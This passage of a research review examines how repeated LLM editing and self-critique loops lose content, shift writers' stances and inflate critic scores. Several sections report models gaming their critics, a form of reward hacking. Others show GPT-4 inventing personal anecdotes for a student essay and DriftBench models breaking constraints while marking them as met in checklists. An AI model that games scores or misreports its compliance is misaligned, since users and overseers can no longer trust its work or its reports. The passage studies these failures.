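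The result applies to a basic set of tools. Microsoft Research cautions that it doesn't represent commercial systems built for a particular kind of work, which it says can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools. Its post gives no measurements of the reduction, but the idea is reasonable. A tool that allows small edits but doesn't require them leaves the model free to rewrite everything. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a stricter interface, in which a contract fixes what an agent may change in a given version of a document and what must stay the same. The agent can't widen that permission partway through an edit.

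### Why later round trips cost less

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in its first round trip. If it had kept the same share every time, the final score would have been

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.556,$$

or about 56. The actual score was 71.5. The same calculation for other models also comes out too low:

| Model | Predicted after 20 edits, at a constant loss | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 80.9 |
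| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 41 | 48.3 |

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip, 3.2% of what remained in the fifth, and 0.8% in the tenth. GPT 5 lost 8.5% in the first trip and about 12% in each of the next two before its losses began to shrink.

Much of the slowdown probably comes from repetition. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier edits. Laban and colleagues tested this on one environment from each of 50 fields. GPT 5.4's score fell from 94.7 after one round trip to 66.9 after ten when it rotated through different edits, but only from 94.0 to 87.1 when it repeated a single edit.

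Suppose a document has five possible edits. Four are harmless, and the fifth destroys 30% of the content the first time a model attempts it and nothing after that. If five separate chains each repeat a different edit, one chain keeps 70% of its content and the others keep all of it, so the average is 94% after one round trip and after ten. If every chain instead rotates through all five edits in random order, the expected average is also 94% after one round trip, but it falls to 70% after five and stays there, because by then every chain has attempted the harmful edit.

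Errors continue to accumulate when a model repeats the same tasks. When the researchers extended the main experiment to 100 edits by cycling through the same tasks, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100. This decline of about half a percent per round trip was a tenth of the initial rate, but it showed no sign of stopping.

Averaging over different documents would also produce a slowdown, even if no single document's loss rate ever changed. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% per round trip. The average after one trip is 94.3, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten trips it is

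$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.886^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

or 65 instead of 56, because the fragile half has less and less left to lose. The Python files come close to being documents that lose nothing.

The loss rate may also fall late in a chain because earlier errors have already damaged the text. An entry that is wrong can become wrong in a new way with little or no effect on the score, and there may be nothing left for a later edit to change. In the round trips that scored below 20, about 8% of the instructions were no longer feasible because earlier errors had removed what they referred to. The published averages don't separate these causes, so a falling loss rate is poor evidence that the model is editing more accurately.

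### A few large errors

Average scores decline smoothly, but individual documents suffer most of their losses in large drops. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a *critical error*. Over 20 edits, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one, as did 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Critical errors made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total losses and between 80% and 98% for every model tested. In many other round trips, the document came back almost perfect.

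Spot checks are therefore unreliable. Only about one run in seven had a critical error in GPT 5.4's first round trip, so someone who checked only that step would usually have found none. But the ten-point threshold measures how much of the document changed, not how much the change matters. One wrong dose in a long list of medicines would fall well below it.

The researchers also separated missing content from wrong content. If the source has $n_{\text{ref}}$ elements, such as ledger entries, the new version has $n_{\text{gen}}$, and the score on a scale from 0 to 1 is $s$, then

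$$\text{coverage} = \min\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{corruption} = \text{coverage} - s.$$

If a ledger comes back from editing with 94 of its 100 entries and a score of 0.70, it has lost 6 points to deletion and 24 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. This method undercounts omissions, because a model that drops five entries and invents five others still has full coverage. However, a second analysis that labelled individual failures by type also found more corruption than deletion. So as models improve, checking a document's length or number of entries will catch a smaller share of the damage.

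### How chains can settle and still lose content

These losses are compatible with the fixed points and two-version cycles in short texts, because a text that is stable under one kind of rewriting can still degrade under another. The short-text experiments repeated the same instruction every round and allowed GPT-5.5 to leave a good sentence alone. In DELEGATE-52, the model must change the document to follow the instruction, and the instruction usually changes from one round to the next. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single edit instead, the scores nearly levelled off.

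The documents also differ, in that a model can rewrite an abstract of perhaps a dozen claims without moving any of them, but to split a ledger it must put every entry in the right file, and it can lose or misplace any of them. GPT 5.2 did slightly worse at this kind of reorganisation than at local changes to the text. Its average score on single round trips also fell from 94.0 for tasks that required one type of operation to 82.6 for tasks that combined five. Most of the damage comes from occasional large errors, so a document can look stable for several rounds and then lose a tenth of its content in one.

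A chain can also settle far from its source text. The translation chains through several languages are an extreme case. Their factuality fell from about 6% after ten round trips to 4% after a hundred. By that score alone, they had almost stopped changing, but only because their factuality was already too low to fall much further.

A revision loop falls between these cases. The critic may ask for a citation in one round and a new structure in the next, so the loop is more like the rotation of edits than repeated paraphrasing. But most comments call for much smaller changes than splitting a ledger into files, so the loss per round should usually be lower than in DELEGATE-52. The risk is greatest when the critic asks the reviser to reorganise the whole text.

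## Which way meaning shifts when a model edits a person's text

Several large studies have measured how models change text written by people, but each tested a single edit, not a revision loop. They can still show whether a model's changes tend to go in the same direction, which affects how far a text drifts over many rounds. If each of 16 rounds moved a text one step left or right at random, the text would typically end up about four steps from where it started, because most of the steps would cancel out. If every round moved it in the same direction, it would end up 16 steps away.

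### Student essays revised by people and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues started from 86 essays in which university students argued for or against self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and revised them after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they could compare every model revision with a human one. They tried five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar only, finishing the essay from its first paragraph, and expanding on its ideas.

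The researchers converted each draft into an embedding and plotted the drafts along the two directions in which they varied most. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions. The models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in the same direction, into a part of the plot with no human essays. For general revisions, gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved them least.

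Vocabulary followed the same pattern. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies in two drafts and $M$ is the average of the two, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The divergence between two drafts is zero when both use the same words equally often, and it rises as they share fewer words. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and gpt-5-mini's divergence was nearly triple the human figure.

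Some edits changed an essay's conclusion. One student gave four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, acknowledged that both sides had valid points, and concluded that the benefits were stronger. A general revision by gpt-5-mini kept the four benefits but reduced the four objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It also called "continued investment and deployment the responsible course", which the student's paragraph had not. In the grammar-only edit described earlier, which left the essay giving a reason for the opposite of its own conclusion, the model also added that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". Both edits made the text more favourable to self-driving cars. The paper describes this as the general tendency, but supports it with examples rather than a count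 of changed conclusions.

The prompts account for some of the change. The paper's "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. With the expert's comments included, the results had an average divergence of 0.57 to 0.62, which is more than Claude's general revisions. The grammar edits also came with the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Without the comments, a grammar edit by Gemini shifted the embedding by 0.012 and one by gpt-5-mini by 0.013. With them, the shifts were 0.033 and 0.042. Removing the comments therefore eliminates roughly two-thirds of the movement in the grammar edits, and some of that movement was probably change the comments requested. The comments can't explain the whole gap between models and people, because the students had the same comments and still changed their essays less.

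A harder problem is that embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. In their general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and raised the number of adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students typically changed the number of any part of speech by less than 5%. If 86 essays all lose pronouns and gain adjectives, their embeddings will probably move in a similar direction even if every argument stays the same. The plot is good evidence that the essays shift in a common direction, but it can't show how much of that shift is a change in meaning.

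In a separate trial with 100 writers, essays on whether money leads to happiness were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position when the writer relied heavily on a model than when the writer had no model. This is weak evidence about editing because participants with access chose how much to use the model, and heavy users had it generate much of the text.

### Posts that move towards one side

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured stance directly in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had nine models edit Twitter posts on six contested topics. Eight of the models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and the ninth, gpt-5.6-luna, is proprietary. They instructed each model in the system prompt to keep the user's voice and meaning, and asked it to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging.

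Each post got a stance score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). To produce it, five classifiers compared the post's embedding with the average embeddings of human posts on either side, and the researchers combined their answers. If the original scores $x$ and the edited version scores $y$, the bias of the edit is

$$\beta = y - x$$

In one post, the writer made a sarcastic remark about critics, supposing that hoping to improve life for everybody "makes me ugly", and added a feminist hashtag. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the remark as a proud statement about being "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of +0.261.

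Google's gemma-3-12b-it pushed posts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models mostly behaved alike, apart from a few combinations of model and topic where the bias was not statistically significant. These averages leave out every post that switched sides, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to publish it. In a loop with no person reading each version, nothing would filter those out, so the reversals matter at least as much:

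| Topic | gpt-5.6-luna, against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna, in favour → against | gemma-3-12b-it, against → in favour | gemma-3-12b-it, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Abortion | 5.6% | 0.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2.3% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Donald Trump | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
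| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19.3% |

The proprietary model reversed far fewer posts, but its reversals on feminism and climate change were just as lopsided. On atheism, the two models' reversals favored opposite sides. Drafting posts from single-sentence arguments produced similar imbalances. For example, gemma-3-12b-it reversed 22% of the arguments for the death penalty and 0.3% of those against it.

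A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict the direction in which its edits will shift a text's meaning. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and the bias of the edits was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models tended to express a favourable opinion but edit posts in the opposite direction.

### Whether the stance scores can be trusted

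The classifiers' combined labels matched the human labels for about 87% of the Twitter posts and only 82% of those on feminism. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had labeled correctly, so a mistake on the edited version would show up as a reversal.

If the classifier's mistakes were random, they should move posts in both directions at similar rates. That is roughly the pattern for gemma-3-12b-it on Trump, but random mistakes would not explain a split of 18.8% one way and 0.9% the other. A classifier could still have a one-sided fault, such as reading a cheerful tone as support. For example, one writer asked Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails and added a hashtag about still voting for her. Qwen3-32B's version was perkier but kept the request and the promise to vote. The score rose from 0.718 to 0.984, although the writer's stance had hardly changed.

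In other cases, the model clearly reversed the meaning. A post that mocked worries about cracking ice ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral-3-8B removed the sarcasm, added a claim that "new research" showed the ice thinning, and ended the post with "#ClimateAction". An editor checking this version against a claim inventory of the original would find a distortion and an invented source.

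The researchers also ran gemma-3-12b-it with prompts that began by assigning it political views, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As the assigned views became more liberal, the bias towards Clinton rose and the bias towards Trump fell, so the scores are sensitive to politics. But the ordinary prompt favoured both politicians, which looks more like a habit of making posts more positive than an ideology. The results on atheism also fit this explanation, since some of the posts labelled as against atheism are Bible verses and expressions of faith, which a more positive edit would strengthen.

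Using human readers to judge changes in meaning avoids the problem of embeddings. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then produced its own paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text, and the writer could edit the result. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from. On scales of 0 to 100, the model's help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 more confident, 9.6 more optimistic and 3.7 less angry. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never produced significant effects in opposite directions.

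The conditions closest to a revision loop are those in which the model received the writer's whole paragraph. In those conditions, average distortion across 20 scales was 6.0 points for "improve" and 4.8 for "rewrite", compared with 10.5 when the model had only a rating. Giving the model more of the writer's text reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. Writers were a weak safeguard because they edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time.

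In a follow-up where the model worked from bullet points, its paragraphs made writers' stances appear 7.4 points more extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance lowered this to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Generating several candidates and choosing the one with the least predicted distortion lowered it to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the model's paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%.

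### Away from the middle, or towards one side

Röttger and colleagues found writers moving away from the middle, whichever side they were on. Tsirtsis and colleagues found posts moving towards one side. These can both happen in the same set of edits. Let $\beta_F$ be the average bias for texts in favour of something and $\beta_A$ the average for texts against it. Then

$$\text{one-sided pull} = \frac{\beta_F + \beta_A}{2}, \qquad \text{outward push} = \frac{\beta_F - \beta_A}{2}.$$

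Suppose, with made-up numbers, that editing shifts supporters' texts by +0.10 and opponents' texts by −0.06. Both groups are then pulled 0.02 toward support and pushed 0.08 toward their own extreme. Readers who rate how extreme each writer seems will mostly notice the push, but averaging the bias over both sides cancels the push and shows only the pull.

The neutral essays about money and happiness are harder to reconcile with this pattern. The most likely explanation is that a model writing an essay on an open question has no stance to preserve and can settle on "it depends", but a model editing a paragraph that already takes a position can amplify it.

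### Content kept, variety lost

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that models keep the core content when they polish a text but make different people's writing more alike. The work, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers more than 880,000 texts, but most of them served to track how published writing changed after ChatGPT's release. The evidence on editing comes from smaller experiments. In one of them, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT.

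Editing reduced the variance of a complexity score by 21% to 50%. The score averages five features, including vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3's grammar edits of abstracts, where the variance rose, though not significantly.

A simple model gives a feel for the size of this. Suppose an edit moves every text the same fraction of the way towards a common value $\nu$:

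$$y = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

The variance is then multiplied by $m^2$. If it falls by 21%, $m \approx 0.89$, and if it falls by 50%, $m \approx 0.71$, so a single edit would move each text between 11% and 29% of the way to the common value.

The evidence that content survived is thinner than the evidence about style. It consists mainly of cosine similarities, 87% of which were above 0.95. But a high cosine doesn't rule out a reversal of meaning. In the audit of a similarity check described earlier, a reversed instruction about a study drug scored 0.96, though that test used a different set-up, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit stories, averaging 2.97 out of 3, where 3 means only minor differences. Even a perfect score on 20 pairs would be compatible with serious changes in up to 14% of rewrites, at 95% confidence. Small changes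 are also easy to overlook in a rewritten text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, model judges approved a planted change in the strength of a claim 23 to 60 percentage points more often when a model had also reworded the surrounding prose.

So the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If an edit changes "perhaps America is not ready" to "America is not ready", most people would say the essay keeps its core content, and it would likely get a 3 on the researchers' scale. But the edit also removes a hedge, which would count as a change of strength in a claim inventory.

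Sourati and colleagues found a different shift, in what the writing suggests about its author. They trained classifiers to guess people's traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The guesses became less accurate, with errors tending towards older, male, Democratic and less empathetic authors. This is evidence of a shared shift in style, and perhaps in tone, but the classifiers didn't measure changes in what the texts claimed.

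### How general the direction is

Edited texts don't seem to simply move towards the style models use when writing from scratch. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested this on 273,420 edited versions of 980 human documents. Text that a model writes from scratch has a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spreads its words more evenly. Edited text had only slightly more variety than human text, and its entropy was lower. These are measures of style, so they don't show how editing affects stance.

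Instructions change the size of the shift more readily than its direction. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, reports that prompts to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but left most of them in the same direction. Narrators became more distant from the events they described, and the rewrites contained fewer causal connectives such as "because". Removing a connective can lose content as well as style, since a text can keep both facts but no longer claim that one caused the other.

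The evidence that models shift text in a common direction is strongest for style. It is fairly good for tone and confidence, where human readers confirm the shift. The direction of shifts in stance depends on the topic and the model, and their size is uncertain because the classifiers partly measure tone. The evidence doesn't support a general rule such as "models make texts more left-wing" or "models make texts more neutral".

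### What a steady pull would do in a loop

Tsirtsis and colleagues use the equation above, with stance in place of complexity, to study what happens when a model edits the posts of many people who influence one another. In their simulations, which used more realistic curves fitted to the edited posts, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single edit. The amplification comes from people reading each other's posts, so the figure doesn't apply to a revision loop.

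The equation itself can describe a loop, if the reviser treats its own output the way it treats a person's text. After $n$ rounds, the stance is

$$x_n = \nu + m^n\,(x_0 - \nu).$$

Suppose a text is moderately against something, with $x_0 = 0.30$, and its reviser has $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.80$ (all three numbers are invented). The first round moves the text to 0.35, and every later round moves it less than the first did. The text is at 0.505, just past the midpoint, by round 5 and at 0.63 by round 10. An editor comparing consecutive versions would never see a change larger than 0.05.

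None of these experiments fed the edited text back in, so whether real loops behave like this is an open question. There is some reason to expect less movement, since GPT-5.5's edits to research abstracts shrank quickly once it was revising its own prose, and a post that is already cheerful has little room to become more so. A critic could also push meaning in the opposite direction, or further in the same one. Running the same loop on matched texts from both sides of a topic would help answer the question. If the supporting and opposing texts both move toward the same side, and the critic didn't ask for that, the loop is causing the shift.

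## When the critic is a language model: does a higher score mean a better text?

When a language model is the critic in a revision loop, the target is often a score, and that score usually goes up. But the score is an imperfect measure of quality, so the loop can raise it either by improving the text or by exploiting the critic's mistakes.

### How a score can rise on its own

Write the critic's score for a version as

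$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is the quality that a careful reader would find and $e$ is the critic's error. A loop that keeps the version with the highest $s$ favours good texts, but it also favours lucky errors. Suppose a reviser writes five new versions that are exactly as good as the source text, and the critic's error is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The best of the six scores will then be about 0.9 points too high on average, even though this critic has no bias at all.

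Real critics also consistently favour certain qualities, perhaps ornate prose, and this shows in their feedback. A reviser that follows the feedback moves the text towards whatever the critic overrates. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, a term from training, where a model's weights (its internal parameters) adapt to a flawed measure. In a revision loop, only the text adapts.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the effect of selection without revision. They had models translate Yoruba sentences into English and score their own translations from 0 (perfect) down to −25. With one translation per sentence, LLaMA2-7B's scores were 8.75 points too high, judged against an automatic metric that uses a human translation as its reference. When the model chose the translation it rated highest out of 32, its scores were 20.9 points too high.

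### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan and colleagues tested this with human readers in 2024, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. In each round, a model prompted to act as a judge gave written feedback and marks out of ten. The same model, now prompted to act as the author, then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

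The researchers also varied how much of the earlier exchange each role could see, either one previous iteration or three. Four combinations and 23 essays gave 92 chains per model. Every version got three kinds of score:

- The *online judge* was the critic inside the loop. It saw earlier versions, and its feedback shaped the next one.
- The *offline judge* was the same model with the same rubric, but it read each essay by itself and had no influence on later versions.
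- The human raters were 23 native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. Three of them marked each essay, and none saw two versions from the same chain.

With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge, which read the essays afresh, stayed close to the humans. So GPT-3.5 could score these essays sensibly outside the revision loop, and the inflation came from its part in that loop. Human and online scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation.

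The gap also depended on what the two roles could see:

| Iterations the author saw | Iterations the judge saw | Gap between online and human scores (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | larger |
| 1 | 3 | not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | not statistically significant |

Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model misread the rubric in the same way when given the same material, so the copy acting as author makes edits that the copy acting as judge scores too highly. As the shared history grows, the opening instructions that separate the two roles also become a smaller share of each copy's context. Context length alone can't explain the gap, because the mismatched pairs were given more text than the pair with one iteration each and still diverged less. But each setting had only 23 chains per model, so gaps that weren't statistically significant may still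 be real.

GPT-4's online scores were also inflated, but the human scores for its later essays rose. Pan and colleagues think stronger models may be less prone to the problem. This could be because a better judge leaves fewer errors to exploit or because a better author makes more real improvements, but comparing two models can't separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern within the LLaMA2 family. The 70B model overrated its own translations, but this bias levelled off after the fifth round, while it kept growing in the 7B and 13B models.

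### What earned the points

Pan and colleagues published one full chain for each model. The GPT-4 chain begins with a general essay about happiness, with no events from the writer's life. The judge's feedback included requests for personal anecdotes in two consecutive rounds.

| Version | Judge's mark for depth | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 6 | |
| 1 | 7 | metaphors about a butterfly and tinted glasses |
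| 2 | 9 | a lonely semester at college and a quotation from Seneca |
| 3 | 10 | a best friend called Lisa, who is a successful lawyer |
| 4 and 5 | 10 | more ornate wording |

GPT-4 made up both the semester and Lisa. The essay comes from a set of college applications, so "during my college years" is an odd phrase for its writer to use. Strictly, the anecdotes aren't semantic drift, because the judge's feedback called for them. But only the student could supply what the feedback called for, and the loop had no step for asking the student. The record of permitted changes should have read "add an anecdote *from the writer*".

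The human raters could not have caught this because they never compared a revision with its original, and their rubric gave top marks for vivid detail. Their scores measure quality, so the higher scores for GPT-4's later essays don't show that those essays stayed true to what the student wrote.

GPT-3.5's chain lost a fact from an essay in which a student promises a choral speaking team that it will finish in the top three in the district. Readers learn in the essay's last line that it did.

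| Version | Depth | Details | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 6 | 5 | |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | new wording throughout |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | a moral about leadership |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | a longer moral, and no result |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | a still longer moral |

The third version is a copy of the second, although the prompt told the author to edit the essay and not just copy it. The same text scored three points lower on these two items. The fourth version regained two of those points while leaving the student's promise unresolved, and the judge never mentioned the missing result. In this chain, random variation in the marks was larger than any penalty for dropping the ending.

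### Better marks for the same mistranslation

Judging each essay afresh was enough to correct GPT-3.5's marks. In translation, that safeguard was weaker. Xu and colleagues ran a loop in which the model saw only the latest version or feedback, without the full history, and accepted a rewrite only if its own score improved. All six models they tested overrated their translations, and the overrating grew over the rounds. A graduate student marked samples of the Yoruba translations before the loop and after ten rounds:

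| Model | Points too generous at the start | Points too generous after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

None of the three models had measurably improved its translations, according to the student's marks. An automatic measure of fluency rose, so the loop had made the sentences smoother without correcting them.

One sentence was about four-month-old mice that had recovered from diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which turns the age into a number of animals and the recovery into an illness. Two revisions left this mistranslation in place but changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated". The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, which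 is a perfect score.

GPT-4 could fix the sentence. When a tool with access to a human translation gave it only the location, type and severity of each error, it got the mice, their age and their recovery right within two revisions. So the weak part of the original loop was the critic. Few real loops, however, have a correct translation for the critic to use.

Models may also favour text in their own style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from a separate system. The paraphrases were generally worse, but each model scored them more generously than the originals. If the reviser and critic are the same model, this preference alone could raise the score over the first few rounds.

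### Right answers revised into wrong ones

Errors introduced by revision are easy to count when each question has one correct answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer for problems, and answer again.

| Test | GPT-3.5, first answer | GPT-3.5, after one review | GPT-4, first answer | GPT-4, after one review |
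|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

In one common-sense question, GPT-3.5 had to choose what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. It correctly chose "puncture wound". When prompted to find problems with this answer, it objected that fencing swords are usually blunt, even though the question specified a sharp one, and switched to "competition".

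An instruction to find problems implies that there are some. GPT-4 Turbo did better when it was simply asked to verify its answer. Its mathematics score still fell, from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense test. Even this gain is little evidence that the model can correct itself, because each question has five options, and two random new guesses at every wrong answer would already bring the score to about 88%.

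A little algebra shows why good drafts are at risk. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the chance that a revision fixes a wrong one, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Revision helps only if

$$(1-a)\,f > a\,b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If half the answers are right before revision, revising raises accuracy as long as the reviser is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a right one. If 95.5% are right, as with GPT-4, the reviser must be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Roughly the same applies to the claims in a text, so a critic that improves a poor draft can damage a careful one.

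Some requirements that a critic enforces belong in the first prompt. Huang and colleagues revisited a task from the original Self-Refine study, in which a model has to write a text that includes 20 to 30 given words. The study's first prompt didn't contain the requirement to use every word, but its feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with the revision loop.

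### One measure up, another down

Bai and colleagues found that their revisions became more harmless but less helpful. They also used a scoring model that combined the two qualities, and this combined score rose with every revision, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the loss of helpfulness. The researchers read samples and found that the first revision removed most of the harmful content and that later improvements were less obvious. They caution that scoring models of this kind become less reliable at high scores, which repeated revision produces.

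A more recent benchmark, DriftBench, tests whether models keep to a brief while trying to improve a text. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with several hard constraints such as a limit on resources. The pressure comes from follow-up requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component", and no critic scores the proposals during the conversation. Kruthof analysed 2,116 of the 2,146 published runs, excluding 30 stray pilot runs.

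After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in answer to a side question. Models did this almost perfectly, but many of their proposals no longer met the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressured runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but broke or stretched at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the breaches that Opus found were mild, but human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of the proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

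Some of this may come from the models following the latest request. A user who asks for one more component might accept a higher cost. But nobody withdrew the original limits, and the models didn't say they were breaking them. The final prompt asked for a checklist of the constraints. When a broken constraint appeared in it, the model marked it as met in 223 of 229 cases and flagged it in none. Asking the reviser whether it has kept to the brief is therefore close to useless. Reminders in the middle of the conversation helped some models and not others, cutting the rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93% to 92% for Llama.

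### Results with newer models

The essay, translation and reasoning experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) ran a similar loop in September 2026 with seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A writer model found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. A grader model marked the project against 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice. Every model worked with every grader, including itself, for 147 runs in total.

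The average score rose from 59% to 76%, and about a third of the rise came from fewer projects getting zero. Much of the improvement looks real, since 116 projects ran without errors at the end, up from 107. But models scored their own final work about nine points higher than other graders did, and roughly half of the movement in scores between rounds was within the variation expected when the same grader scores the same work again.

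The critic's feedback also explains only part of the improvement, since extra time alone can raise a writer's score. Alexander gave the writers the same two extra sessions without feedback. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained little without comments, their final projects averaged 74% when other models graded them, compared with 78% with feedback.

Feedback raised the score of Opus 5.5, the strongest writer, by only three points and Haiku's by 46, partly because Haiku had far more room to improve. Weaker graders generally didn't improve stronger writers, as the inequality above would predict. In 44% of the final projects, the model misidentified itself as another company's product, which a grader that sees only the project files can't easily check.

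Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, found a similar split between the benefit of feedback and the benefit of another attempt. They had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patents and revise them over four rounds. With Sol at its lowest reasoning setting, a model judge's score for the drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when Sol received the judge's feedback, and to 6.33 when it was only asked to improve the draft.

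They also asked a patent attorney to mark 22 drafts. The attorney's overall scores correlated with the judge's at 0.72, though the judge's were nearly two points higher. The correlation was highest for the figures, at 0.83. It was only 0.10 for the strength of the patent's claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. The attorney and the judge gave very similar marks for claim strength, so the low correlation may reflect how little the marks varied. The attorney compared finished drafts and didn't test whether revision had improved them. The researchers warn that a higher judge score doesn't establish an improvement by professional standards.

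Whether a method appears to improve the text can depend on the judge. *STRIVE* (2026) compares ways of generating text to a specified level of plausibility. For two generators, a GPT judge gave its top rating to 28.3% of the outputs from a method without iteration and 74.8% of those from an iterative one. A Qwen judge's figures were 51.7% and 48.7%. For the other generators, Qwen had also supplied the feedback, so its favourable scores there aren't an independent check.

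Some loops have no outside check. In *HLER* (2026), a system for writing economics papers, the model whose feedback guided the revisions also scored them. The average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of ten over 12 runs. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3. This is plausible for a loop that mostly revises the exposition, but no human confirmed the gains.

Refinement helps when the feedback identifies a specific fault. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields and found that most gained little from five rounds of refining their answers on their own but improved greatly with specific feedback. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), extra iterations raised scores in competition mathematics, though the gains levelled off early, and results on open-ended tasks were mixed.

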